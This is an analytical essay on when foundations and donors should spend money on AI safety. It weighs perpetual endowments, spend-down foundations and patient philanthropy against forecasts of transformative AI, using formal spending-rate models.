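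The Washington Examiner's *Money at Work*, a review of a book about Olin, repeats Rosenwald's view that foundations with an end date take more risks and achieve more. But Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reports that in a survey of 850 foundations, the limited-life foundations were difficult to distinguish from the others. If a deadline changed behavior as much as Rosenwald thought, the difference should have been easier to see.

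Most of the favorable evidence comes from people close to the foundations or to the cause. Ascoli is Rosenwald's grandson. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *In Their Own Words* (2021) bases its case studies on conversations with philanthropic leaders. Capital Research Center's history of the debate (1998) was written by someone who openly favors closing foundations within 25 years of the donor's death. Nobody has a reason to write the history of a foundation that spent everything and achieved little, so the published cases are probably better than average.

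Nobody has compared these foundations with similar ones that chose to last. The donors who set an end date may be more impatient or more committed to one problem, and Irene Diamond might have paid for the laboratory without a deadline. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a permanent foundation that then had about $2B, also acted early on AIDS. Nash notes that it was the only foundation in the New York area listed with a declared focus on AIDS in a directory covering 1985 and 1986. However, it mostly supported care for patients, and Joseph had found that few foundations wanted to pay for basic research.

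### When nobody knows the deadline

The Diamond Foundation could plan around its closing date by raising its grants gradually and paying for an expansion in its last year. It could expect other funders to support the center afterward, because AIDS research would still be useful in 1997. But if transformative AI ends people's ability to influence the outcome, no funder's remaining money will help, and nobody will be able to finish the work later.

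Olin wanted his foundation to close after his chosen successors died, and he couldn't know when that would be. Its longtime president, William Simon, died in 2000, and the foundation then had about five years to make its last grants. Waiting was safe because a grant to a law school was still useful after Simon's death. A funder that waits for transformative AI before spending down may not have years afterward in which its grants are still useful.

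An uncertain deadline also makes slow projects riskier. With the same illustrative hazard rate of 20% a year, a laboratory that takes three and a half years to open has a 54% chance of opening after transformative AI arrives. The Diamond board first discussed AIDS in July 1985, and by the end of that year the foundation had given $150,000 each to researchers at New York University and Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center. A grant that takes five months to reach an existing team has about a 9% chance of arriving too late.

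## When is it better to give later than now?

Rosenwald and Lowell argued about permanent funds mostly from experience. In the past two decades, philosophers and economists connected with *effective altruism*, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar, have compared how fast money grows with how fast good opportunities disappear and how likely a donor is to lose the money before giving it. Many of them are *longtermists*, who give great weight to people who will live centuries from now. Most of this work doesn't assume that transformative AI is near, and much of it favors *patient philanthropy*, investing money now to give a larger sum much later.

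### Reasons to wait

At a 5% real return, money grows to 4.3 times its original value in 30 years, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019). The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If More Now, Less Later* (2013) that any positive return is a reason to wait, as long as people will need help just as much later. Someone who saves a dollar expects it to do them more good later than anything it could buy today, including medicine or training with lasting benefits. So if the people a donor wants to help have savings, or could borrow more than they do, their choices suggest that the donor's dollar would help them more if given later.

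The argument fails for people who have no savings and can't borrow, including many of the world's poorest. It also covers only help that people could have bought for themselves, and nobody can buy themselves a solution to AI safety. Hanson himself suggested waiting only until the end of the donor's life, because a longer wait creates tax problems and makes it harder to control how others use the money.

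The economist Philip Trammell (2018) added an argument from investors' impatience in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*. Suppose investments return 7%, and 2 percentage points of that exist only because investors prefer to have things sooner. The cost of providing a given amount of welfare then rises by only 5% a year, so a donor who cares equally about this year and next can do about 2% more good by waiting. The same reasoning applies again next year, so it seems the donor should never give. Trammell answers that the opportunity must end at some point. Someone may seize the fund, good investments may run out as the world gets richer, or the world itself may end.

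In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) argues that poor families could invest a gift themselves, and that donors should respect their choice if they would rather spend it. Trammell replied that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than people are for themselves. This dispute matters little for AI safety because Trammell had already limited his 2018 argument to donors who buy welfare directly, which excludes those who fund research.

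What a donor learns by waiting could matter more than either investment growth or impatience. By the estimates MacAskill cites, it costs about $3,500 to save a life by distributing bednets against malaria, while the US government pays about $7M to save one at home. A donor who learns this and switches from American programs to bednets could do 2,000 times as much good, a larger gain than any ordinary investment earns in a lifetime.

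Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) estimates how much good a donor with $1M could do by waiting ten years, compared with giving now. It multiplies three factors: financial growth, the chance that the money still reaches good causes, and how much better the best available opportunities will be by then. For longtermist giving, it estimates a 70% probability that waiting does more good. On average, waiting does nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. A 5% real return multiplies the money by only 1.6 over ten years, so the ninefold average comes mainly from learning about better opportunities. The estimate for learning rests largely on a survey of experts who disagreed. For helping people alive today, where research is further along, the average drops to 2.1 times and the probability that waiting is better drops to 50%.

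Somebody also has to pay for the learning. If every donor waits for better research, nobody funds the research.

A donor can also wait for one exceptional opportunity, a strategy that MacAskill calls "watch then pounce". In his example, the best opportunity today is worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that one worth 2 will appear, and if it doesn't, the best existing option gets 20% worse. There is a 52% chance that the better opportunity will appear within seven years, so waiting that long for it is worth 1.04. With no time limit, waiting is worth nearly 2. But if the donor also has a 10% chance each year of losing the money or the motivation, waiting is worth only about 1 even without a time limit, roughly the same as giving now.

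### Reasons to give now

Good opportunities get used up. Eradicating smallpox cost about $1.6B in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, at most about $27 per life. Polio and measles have been much harder to eradicate. MacAskill thinks that, on the whole, opportunities are getting worse, because the world is getting richer and other donors take the best ones first. He considers this especially important when donors with similar values will soon have much more money. AI safety donors are in that position today, since the Anthropic pledges could multiply the field's funding.

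Whether it is better to give later can depend on how fast giving opportunities get worse, and estimates for global poverty conflict. Bouchard compares giving $10B now, which saves at least 1.8 million lives at $5,500 each, with investing it at 7% for a century, which would turn it into $8.68T. If the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $7.5M, and the larger sum would save only about 1.2 million lives. This assumes that the cost of saving a life rises by 7.5% a year, faster than the 7% return. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* instead uses a 5.2% real return on stocks and the past growth of incomes at the top of the world's poorest tenth, 2.62% a year. On those figures, a donor who gives people cash does about 2.5% more good for each year of waiting. This assumes that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. GiveWell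 sometimes assumes that a dollar's value falls faster as income rises, which would reduce the gain from waiting to about 1% a year, and a modest risk of losing the money would cancel that gain.

Some donors argue that giving now earns a return of its own. Studies have put the yearly return on iron roofs for poor households at 7% to 48%, and on unconditional cash transfers at 30% to 39%. MacAskill replies that the donor can't reinvest these gains. Recipients spend them, and the benefits spread through the economy, eventually growing no faster than the economy does, at about 2.25% a year. A later gift would start a similar chain of benefits, so the high initial return isn't a reason to hurry.

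Fundraising can be an exception. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, and its most cautious estimate is that each dollar it receives leads to $6 in donations to the charities it recommends. If some of that money goes to groups that raise still more, the gains compound. Founders Pledge left such gifts out of its ninefold estimate and thinks they could do at least as well as investing. The gains from AI safety training programs probably compound too, because a researcher who joins the field this year may be able to supervise newcomers in a few years.

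### How much should a patient donor spend each year?

A donor doesn't have to choose between giving everything and giving nothing. Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, applies a model that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928 to a philanthropist who is the only funder of a cause. It uses three quantities:

- r is the real return on the fund's investments.
- δ (delta) is the discount rate, the amount by which the expected value of a future result falls for each year of delay. A patient donor cares just as much about future people, so δ reflects only practical losses, such as the chance that the money will disappear or become useless.
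- η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending in a given year becomes less effective. If spending doubles, the last dollar does half as much good when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

The best spending rate follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the donor moves one dollar from this year to next year. It grows to 1+r dollars, but the good each dollar does counts for only 1−δ as much. Under the best plan the donor can't gain by moving it, so the last dollar spent next year must do less good than the last dollar spent this year, by a factor of about 1+r−δ.
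2. The last dollar does less good only if total spending is higher. If spending grows at a rate g, the value of the last dollar falls by about η × g a year. So η × g = r − δ, which gives g = (r − δ)/η.
3. A fund that spends a share s of its capital each year grows at r − s. If its spending grew faster than that, it would run out; if more slowly, it would pile up money that it never used. So r − s = g, and the best spending rate is:

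s = r − (r − δ)/η

With a 5% return and a 0.5% discount rate, the best spending rate is 0.5% a year if η is 1, and 5 − 4.5/2 = 2.75% if η is 2. A donor with $100M would start by spending $0.5M or $2.75M a year. As the fund grew, spending would reach the $5M a year of an ordinary perpetual endowment after about 52 years in the first case and 27 in the second.

| Discount rate | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
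|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Always wait | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2% | Always wait | 2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |

When δ is lower than r, the donor should spend less than the return, because the money grows faster than its expected usefulness falls. Spending the whole return, as a perpetual endowment does, is best only when δ equals r. When δ is higher, as it would be with a high hazard rate from AI, the donor should also spend capital.

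The answer depends heavily on η, which nobody has measured for AI safety. If η is 0.5, extra spending loses effectiveness so slowly that a patient donor should always wait, and Trammell's paradox returns. The answer depends just as much on how giving opportunities change. If they get 3% worse each year, δ rises from 0.5% to 3.5%, and the best rate is 3.5% or 4.25%. If learning makes them 1% better each year, δ becomes negative, and at η = 1 the donor should always wait.

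The formula is meant for someone who provides most of a cause's money. A donor with $100,000 gives too little to make the next grant noticeably less effective, so η hardly matters, and the donor should give everything in whichever year seems best. Founders Pledge makes a similar distinction and warns that its advice to wait is less valid above about $100M. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, so they can't follow either of the patient rates, though a donor-advised account can.

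### Will a fund keep its purpose?

Dickens builds the discount rate from separate risks. Published estimates of human extinction imply a chance of 0.0013% to 0.26% a year. For expropriation, Dickens counts two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, whose governments seized assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018. Weighted by market size, that is a risk of about 0.05% a year, which Dickens doubles to allow for governments that take money only from particular owners. Dickens lists AI separately, at up to 3%, based on forecasts that are now out of date.

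A larger danger is *value drift*, in which the people who control the money stop using it as the donor intended. Trammell quickly surveyed institutions from roughly the past thousand years and very tentatively estimated that those designed to last have about a 0.5% chance each year of losing their money or their purpose. A fund facing that risk has a 61% chance of surviving a century intact and an 8% chance of surviving five centuries. The true risk could easily be higher, because institutions that failed early are less likely to have left records.

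Individuals drift much faster, at about 10% a year by Dickens's estimate, and even this may be low. In one analysis, about 60% of people in effective altruism were still involved after four to five years, which implies that about 11% left each year. In a poll of one person's contacts, 45% were still involved after five years, which implies that about 15% left each year. One survey suggests that richer people drift less.

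A donor-advised fund partly protects against donors changing their minds. Donors can't spend the money in it on themselves, but they can still lose interest in AI safety and give it to an art museum. In *Give Later*, the economist Eva Vivalt prefers such a fund to private saving partly for this reason.

MacAskill doesn't think every change in a donor's values is a loss. If donors change their views after careful thought and discussion, he says, their earlier selves should defer to the new views. But if a donor's income rises and the donor then decides that nobody has much duty to give, self-interest is a more likely explanation than careful thought.

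### Can high returns last for centuries?

In the best-known attempt at patient philanthropy, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790, to grow for 200 years. By 1990 Boston had about $5M and Philadelphia $2.3M. Hanson's *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* uses the two funds to show how much compound interest could help distant generations, but it also calculates that they grew by only 2.2% and 1.8% a year after inflation. At 5%, each would have grown about 17,000-fold, rather than 76-fold and 35-fold. The cities spent part of the money after the first hundred years, as Franklin's will allowed, so the investments did somewhat better than these figures suggest, but they still earned far less than the stock market's average.

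*Investment and Inefficient Charity* (Alexander, 2013) describes a talk in which Hanson claimed that investment returns have exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. Even if that is true of investments in general, a single fund can't outgrow the economy forever. Suppose a fund starts with one millionth of the world's wealth, spends nothing and earns 5% a year, while total wealth grows at 2.25%. The fund would own everything in about 520 years. Its returns would have to fall long before then, or a government would step in.

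Bouchard is nearly certain that governments would outlaw patient philanthropy if funds tried to accumulate wealth on this scale. That seems likely, and it means the risk of expropriation grows with the size of the fund, so Dickens's historical figure is too low for a very large fund. Bouchard also cites the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. That claim is too strong, at least for the United States, where donor-advised funds have no minimum payout.

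None of this is a serious problem for someone who plans to wait 20 years. At a real return of 2%, the formula still gives a spending rate of only 0.5% or 1.25% a year, but the donor gains much less by following it.

### How do other donors react?

Most causes have several funders, some more patient than others. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that under standard assumptions a patient philanthropist should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. If impatient donors are already spending faster than the patient philanthropist thinks best, spending more now makes the imbalance worse. It is better to save the money for later years, when the impatient donors will have run out.

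The impatient donors can take advantage of this. In the simplest cases that Trammell (2021) models in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, they pay for everything at first and the patient donor pays for everything afterward. They can therefore spend their whole budget early without leaving the cause unfunded later, which Trammell describes as a first-mover advantage.

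The wait can be extremely long. In a comment on *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Trammell guessed that if one patient donor and one impatient donor are equally rich, the patient donor should start spending after about 50 years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait around a thousand years, and would probably never get that far. Trammell still thinks waiting has the highest expected value in that case, but anyone who doubts that a fund can last that long has good reason to disagree.

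Waiting can be the better choice even during a crisis. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, Trammell thought patient donors should probably hold on to their money, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay to address problems of that kind. He favored spending on opportunities that have a large long-term effect and that impatient funders neglect.

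Few donors have followed this advice. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (Hoeijmakers, 2021) describes a fund that Founders Pledge launched with $1M to invest for the long term. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund now has $3.25M. It makes one small grant a year to keep in practice. In 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, less than 0.2% of its present size and below even the lowest rate in the table. It plans to give much more when an extraordinary opportunity or need arises, which could take years, decades or centuries.

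### Is this an unusually influential time?

Longtermists disagree most about whether people living now have an unusual chance to affect the future. If they do, saving for a more ordinary time is a mistake. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020) traces the idea for the fund to Trammell's early work and to a forum post in which MacAskill doubted that this is the most influential time in history. MacAskill argued mainly from base rates. If civilization could last a million more centuries, the prior probability that this one matters most is tiny, and he didn't think the evidence was strong enough to overcome it. Dickens notes that if this argument is right, most estimates of the current discount rate are far too high.

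Starting from the assumption that every century is equally likely to be decisive favors later centuries too much. If people destroy civilization in this century, no later century can be decisive, so an early century with dangerous new technology can matter more than a typical one.

A donor deciding whether to give now should compare today's opportunities with those in the years when a fund would spend its money, and doesn't need to believe that this is the most influential century. Over 50 years at 5%, money grows about 11.5-fold, or about ninefold after allowing for a 0.5% yearly chance of losing it. Giving now is therefore better if today's opportunities are more than about nine times as good as those available in 50 years. For a donor who would wait only ten years, they need to be about 1.6 times as good, which is much easier to believe.

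Believing that the present is unusually important doesn't necessarily favor spending faster. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists spend rather than save, though it considers the case for saving slightly stronger for urgent longtermists. Someone who expects a crisis within a few years may want cash ready for it, whereas someone with a century to wait can put the money into people and research that take decades to produce results.

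### Why a nonprofit shouldn't simply copy a patient donor

MacAskill notes that people expect a university to preserve its endowment but most charities to spend what they receive, and he suspects status quo bias. He may be partly right, but an operating nonprofit also has good reasons to spend faster than a donor.

A donor can cut spending to almost nothing and raise it again decades later, but a research group that did this would lose its researchers. If MIRI spent 2.75% of its $26.3M each year, it would have about $720,000 a year for work that now costs about $8M a year. At 0.5%, it would have about $130,000. It would need about $290M to support its current work at 2.75%.

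Donors can also do the waiting themselves. Someone who keeps $1M in a donor-advised fund for 20 years can then give it to whichever organization is best at the time. If a nonprofit keeps the same $1M for 20 years, the donor loses that choice and gains nothing, unless they would otherwise have changed their mind. So the case for waiting, if right, is mostly a reason for donors to delay their gifts. Donors who have already given a nonprofit money for research presumably want it to do the research rather than save the money. A fund created for patient giving is different because its donors have chosen to wait.

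An AI safety nonprofit may also be producing the knowledge that patient donors are waiting for. MacAskill lists research and young organizations among the things a donor can fund now to make better decisions later. If an AI safety group tests a method this year and finds that it fails, later donors can avoid paying for it.

A nonprofit that receives a windfall can, like a donor, choose when to give part of it away. The Future of Life Institute needs money every year for its own staff and campaigns, but it could make its grants to other charities now or in ten years, to recipients that may not exist yet. The arguments about patient giving apply in full to the grant money.

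## How much faster should a funder spend if transformative AI may be near?

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a highest discount rate for AI of about 3% a year, derived from a 2020 forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. A funder who expects AGI within a few years needs a much higher discount rate, which also raises their best spending rate.

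### Arrival as a discount rate

If transformative AI would make unspent money useless, a dollar saved for next year has value only if AI has not arrived by then. The hazard rate of AI's arrival is therefore added to δ, the discount rate in the spending formula. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general rule for decisions in economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning, which is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate and act when the two are equal. They consider the hazard of never collecting the reward the most important source of discounting.

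The best spending rate depends on η, which measures how quickly extra spending in a year loses effectiveness. With a 5% return and a total discount rate of 20% a year, the best rate is 5 + 15/1 = 20% if η is 1, and 5 + 15/2 = 12.5% if η is 2. At the 20% rate, a $100M fund spends about $20M in the first year. Its capital shrinks by about 15% a year and halves roughly every four and a half years, but it never reaches zero. The five-year spend-down pays $23.1M every year and then stops, which is a worse plan for a funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive.

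If the hazard rate is constant, a median of m years implies an annual rate of 1 − 0.5^(1/m), which is 6.7% for a ten-year median, 12.9% for five years and 20.6% for three. These are also the best spending rates if η is 1 and there are no other risks. Under those assumptions, a funder with a ten-year median should spend at only a slightly higher rate than a perpetual endowment, while one with a three-year median should spend at about four times the endowment's rate.

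Uncertainty about the hazard rate can greatly change the answer. If a funder thinks the rate is equally likely to be 40% or 2% a year, their estimated chance that transformative AI arrives this year is 21%. If three years pass without its arrival, the 40% rate becomes much less likely, and the funder's estimate for the next year falls to about 9%. The formula doesn't apply in this case because it assumes a constant rate.

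If η is 1, the funder should instead divide today's capital among future years in proportion to the chance that money will still matter in each. This year's share is one divided by the expected number of years in which money matters. That expectation is 2.5 years on the first view and 50 on the second, or about 26 on average, so the best spending rate is just under 4%. A funder certain of a constant 21% hazard rate would spend 21%. The uncertain funder spends much less because it has to provide for an even chance that money will matter for decades.

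### A model in which leftover money has value

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) tests the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending, using a model in which one funder represents everyone who supports AI safety research. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. If the field has done enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives, and the funder gets value equal to the logarithm of its remaining money. If not, everyone dies and the value is zero.

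The model has six inputs: starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a spread for both the arrival date and the amount of research needed. Both unknowns follow a *log-normal distribution*, so the true figure for each is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it.

If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, which was typical of expert surveys at the time, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% a year. The peak begins within a few decades of 2050, and spending falls later if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is 100 years away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that.

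These rates are low mainly because the funder values money left over after transformative AI arrives. When Dickens gave leftover money no value in an earlier draft, the funder spent far more each decade, sometimes everything. The model also lets the funder turn any amount of money into research instantly, so the funder loses nothing by starting late. A real field has to train people first, which is a reason to start spending earlier than the model suggests.

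Dickens also tried the model with labor in place of money, which is closer to the choice an operating nonprofit faces. If the field has 1% of the labor it needs, and recruiting and training expand it by 20% a year, everyone should work on growth until the median date of 2050. That result depends on the field sustaining this growth rate for decades.

### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model. A single funder again controls all the money, but its only goal is to maximize the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value. It can spend on research, which includes safety knowledge and trained researchers, or on influence over how companies develop AI. The model treats both as stocks that grow with spending and decay over time.

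With Cook's own guesses for the inputs, and x for yearly spending, the stocks change as follows:

- Research grows by x^0.3 a year and loses 3% of its value. Doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research.
- Influence grows by x^0.2 a year, multiplied by two factors. One rises with the influence the funder already has, and the other falls as more groups compete for developers' attention. Influence loses about half its value every 2.8 years.
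- Unspent money grows at 20% a year at first, slowing toward 8.5%.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the field is. The chance of success, Q, is an S-shaped function of preparedness: it rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. With p(t) as the probability that AGI arrives at time t and d as a 2% discount rate for other risks, the funder maximizes:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

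The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year. A problem is easy if the chance of success would have been 25% had AGI arrived in 2022, medium if it would have been 10%, and hard if 4%.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
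| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI safety community was spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that it should spend at least 5%.

The S-shaped curve explains why a hard problem calls for the fastest spending if timelines are short and the slowest if they are long. On the flat lower part of the curve, a little more preparedness achieves almost nothing. A funder with decades can save until it can afford to reach the steep part, while one with eight years has to try to reach it right away. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction* describes an extreme case, in which a philanthropist trying to prevent extinction should spend nothing until the fund reaches a certain size.

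Better timing is moderately valuable in these models. Compared with spending only the investment returns, the best schedule usually raises U by 5% to 15%. In the same model, 50% more money raises U by 22%, so a 15% gain from timing is worth about as much as having a third more money. Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, found gains of 19% to 29% over spending at a constant rate, depending on the cause, and called spending strategies "only moderately important".

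The funder should spend faster if the discount rate is higher, if it has more money, or if extra spending loses effectiveness more slowly. It should spend more slowly if its money grows more slowly. Less obviously, it should spend faster if it will get a *fire alarm*, a short period in which it knows that AGI is about to arrive. An alarm that lets it spend 10% of its money over six months raises U by 36%. Cook and Corlouer left the fire alarm out of the results in the table.

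The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five. A month later he let nearly all of them vary at random and looked for the policy that did best on average. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterward. These figures come from few samples, but they are more useful to a funder than the 35%, because no funder knows which row and column of the table match its situation.

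### Objections and replies

Trammell raised two objections. The first is that a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how other funders will react, as in Trammell's model of patient and impatient donors. Cook replied that treating the AI safety community as one actor works well enough because its members share a goal. This was reasonable in 2022, when a few funders held most of the money, but the OpenAI Foundation and the donors at Anthropic have weakened the argument.

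The second objection is that the value of spending after a fire alarm seemed to depend on whether one counts money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook answered that the main results assume no alarm and so avoid the problem. He later called the alarm part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed corrected results. The 36% figure is therefore unreliable, though the table doesn't depend on it.

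Some readers thought spending so much faster would be a mistake, which suggested a flaw in the model. In the model, an extra dollar always does some good, but a real field can run out of good projects or get a reputation for waste that harms it later. Cook and Corlouer also left out research paid for by others, which they consider a serious weakness, especially for people with long timelines.

Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model, which is more relevant to a research team than to a donor. The team can either build capacity, such as skills and trust, or use it up on urgent work that soon loses its value. In the model, the team should in every case begin its most intense work *after* the most likely arrival date of transformative AI. This result struck readers as absurd, and one asked whether it refuted the model.

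The short-timeline case had a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and 75% by 2040. A log-normal curve through those points peaks around 2024, long before its median, so the team was still advised to start well within the period when AGI might arrive. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls, and they assumed that capacity grows by 40% a year, slowing to 20%. That growth rate is the assumption most open to doubt. They also admit that their curve gives very little probability to the first few years, and that a more realistic one would favor more urgent work immediately.

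### Spending from a donor-advised fund

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, May 2026) presents a simpler model for a personal decision. Dickens had put much of the money he earned at a technology startup into a donor-advised fund and wanted to know how much of it to give each year. He assumes that money loses its value when AI transforms the world. Early gifts can have compounding effects, while later ones benefit from better information. He is unsure which advantage matters more, so he would like to give the same amount every year until the transformation.

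If transformative AI is five years away, the funder should give 20% of the starting sum each year, and if it is ten years away, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, the funder splits the fund in half and runs both plans, which means giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. For a full range of possible dates, let p(t) be the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t. The share of the starting sum given in year T is then the sum of p(t)/t over every t from T onward.

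If the median estimate puts transformative AI seven years away, Dickens should give about 20% of the fund in the first year and less each year after that. He advises recalculating before every gift, if only because another year has passed without transformative AI.

We can calculate which η this rule matches, although Dickens doesn't derive it from a measure of how much good the gifts do. If we ignore investment returns, the best amount to spend each year is proportional to the chance that money still matters then, raised to the power 1/η. In the two-date example, that chance is 100% for five years and 50% for the next five. If η is 1, the best gifts are 13.3% a year and then 6.7%, and if η is 0.5, they are 16% and then 4%. Dickens's 15% and 5% match an η of about 0.63, which is fairly close to the 0.7 and 0.8 that Cook's guesses for research and influence imply before accounting for the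 S-shaped curve.

A commenter objected that the model leaves out investment returns, which might be 50% to 100% a year for funds that bet on AI. Dickens replied that adding his usual assumption of a 5% return would change the results little, and that a few years of very high returns are no reason to expect more. The return doesn't affect the best spending rate when η = 1, but at a lower η, a high enough return would make it better to wait even if the hazard rate is high.

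### What the forecasts of late 2026 imply

Many of these inputs are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed the funder had $4B, based on an estimated $32.3B held by donors in effective altruism. More than half of that $32.3B was Bankman-Fried's fortune, and FTX went bankrupt 18 days after they published. They expected the field's money to grow smoothly, but it fell sharply and may now multiply when Anthropic's donors can sell their shares. Their shortest timeline put the median arrival of transformative AI about eight years away. Dickens's 2026 charts are also out of date for anyone who accepts the November forecasts. One chart rules out arrival within three years, whereas the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

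The code for these models is public, so a funder can enter its own dates. Dickens's rule is simple enough to apply by hand. Suppose a funder sees a 50% chance that money stops mattering at the end of 2027, 20% at the end of 2028, 20% at the end of 2031 and 10% at the end of 2046. The table shows the share of today's fund that it should spend each year, ignoring investment returns.

| Rule | 2027 | 2028 | Each year, 2029–2031 | Each year, 2032–2046 |
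|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens (2026) | 64.5% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| η = 0.5 | 60% | 15% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| η = 1 | 26% | 13% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| η = 2 | 12% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 3.9% |

The same forecast can justify spending from 12% to 65% of the fund in the first year. Funders who argue only about timelines may be missing the larger disagreement about how quickly extra spending stops helping.

The dates in the table are when money stops mattering, which may be later than when AI reaches a given capability. If every date is two years later, first-year spending falls from 64.5% to 25% under Dickens's rule, and from 26% to 17% with η at 1. A funder that thinks its money will stay useful for two years after superhuman AI researchers arrive can therefore spend much more slowly than one that thinks the outcome will be settled immediately.

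The expert panel's timelines are much longer, with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and they lead to very different spending rates. With a log-normal curve through those two points, Dickens's rule gives a rate of about 5.5% in the first year, and η = 1 gives about 2%. On that forecast, an ordinary endowment already spends at a sensible rate.

A funder that can't decide between these forecasts may not need a precise estimate, but being very confident in either one is risky. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a median of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the wrong one could raise U by 20% to 40% by correcting the mistake. Changing its confidence by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference, and even moving from 40% to 60% made little. In his summary, Cook reports a larger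 loss for funders who wrongly expect the later date, but in his detailed results the loss is larger for those who wrongly expect the earlier one, especially if the problem is hard.

None of these three models properly accounts for the expected growth in other people's giving, which MacAskill counts as a reason to give now. If η is 1 and total spending on AI safety triples by 2028, the last dollar spent that year will do a third as much good as the last dollar spent now. A 5% return can't make up for that. An existing funder should therefore spend faster than its timelines alone suggest if it believes the Anthropic money will reach the field, and more slowly if it doubts this.

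### Should near-arrival worlds count for more?

So far we have based a funder's spending only on how likely each arrival date is, and not on how much difference its money would make in each case. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) argues that people should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone suggests. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each addition to their work matters more. People who start later can also help prepare for a late arrival, but only people working now can prepare for an early one.

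Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, the value of a little more work is roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that anyone will do before the deadline. The value of work on early arrival, relative to work on later arrival, is then the product of three ratios, for which he used the median estimates of a few colleagues:

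- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival.
- Work done today was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people can see more clearly what it will require.
- Later arrival would receive ten times as much work in total.

The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on later arrival. In a second model, work attracts more work, and both fields keep growing exponentially until the deadline. The advantage of early arrival then depends only on how much work each problem has received so far. With three times as much past work on later arrival, the result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two.

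The probability ratio has changed most since then. The expert panel forecasts about a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 60% chance that it arrives between then and 2100, a ratio of one third. With the other estimates unchanged, the first model then favors early arrival by five to one and the second is neutral. Both models favor early arrival for someone who thinks it at least as likely as later arrival. However, the ratios come from between five and eight people, who disagreed enough to reverse the conclusion.

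A reply to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines* argues that the near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that people think about it more practically. It also argues that most safety work can achieve more if timelines are short, because the risk is higher. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues instead that the field already puts too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

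Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a version of its comparison of three dates for fully automated AI research, disputes the usual case for prioritizing short timelines. It points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without a takeover is likely to go well. The benefit is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of that future.

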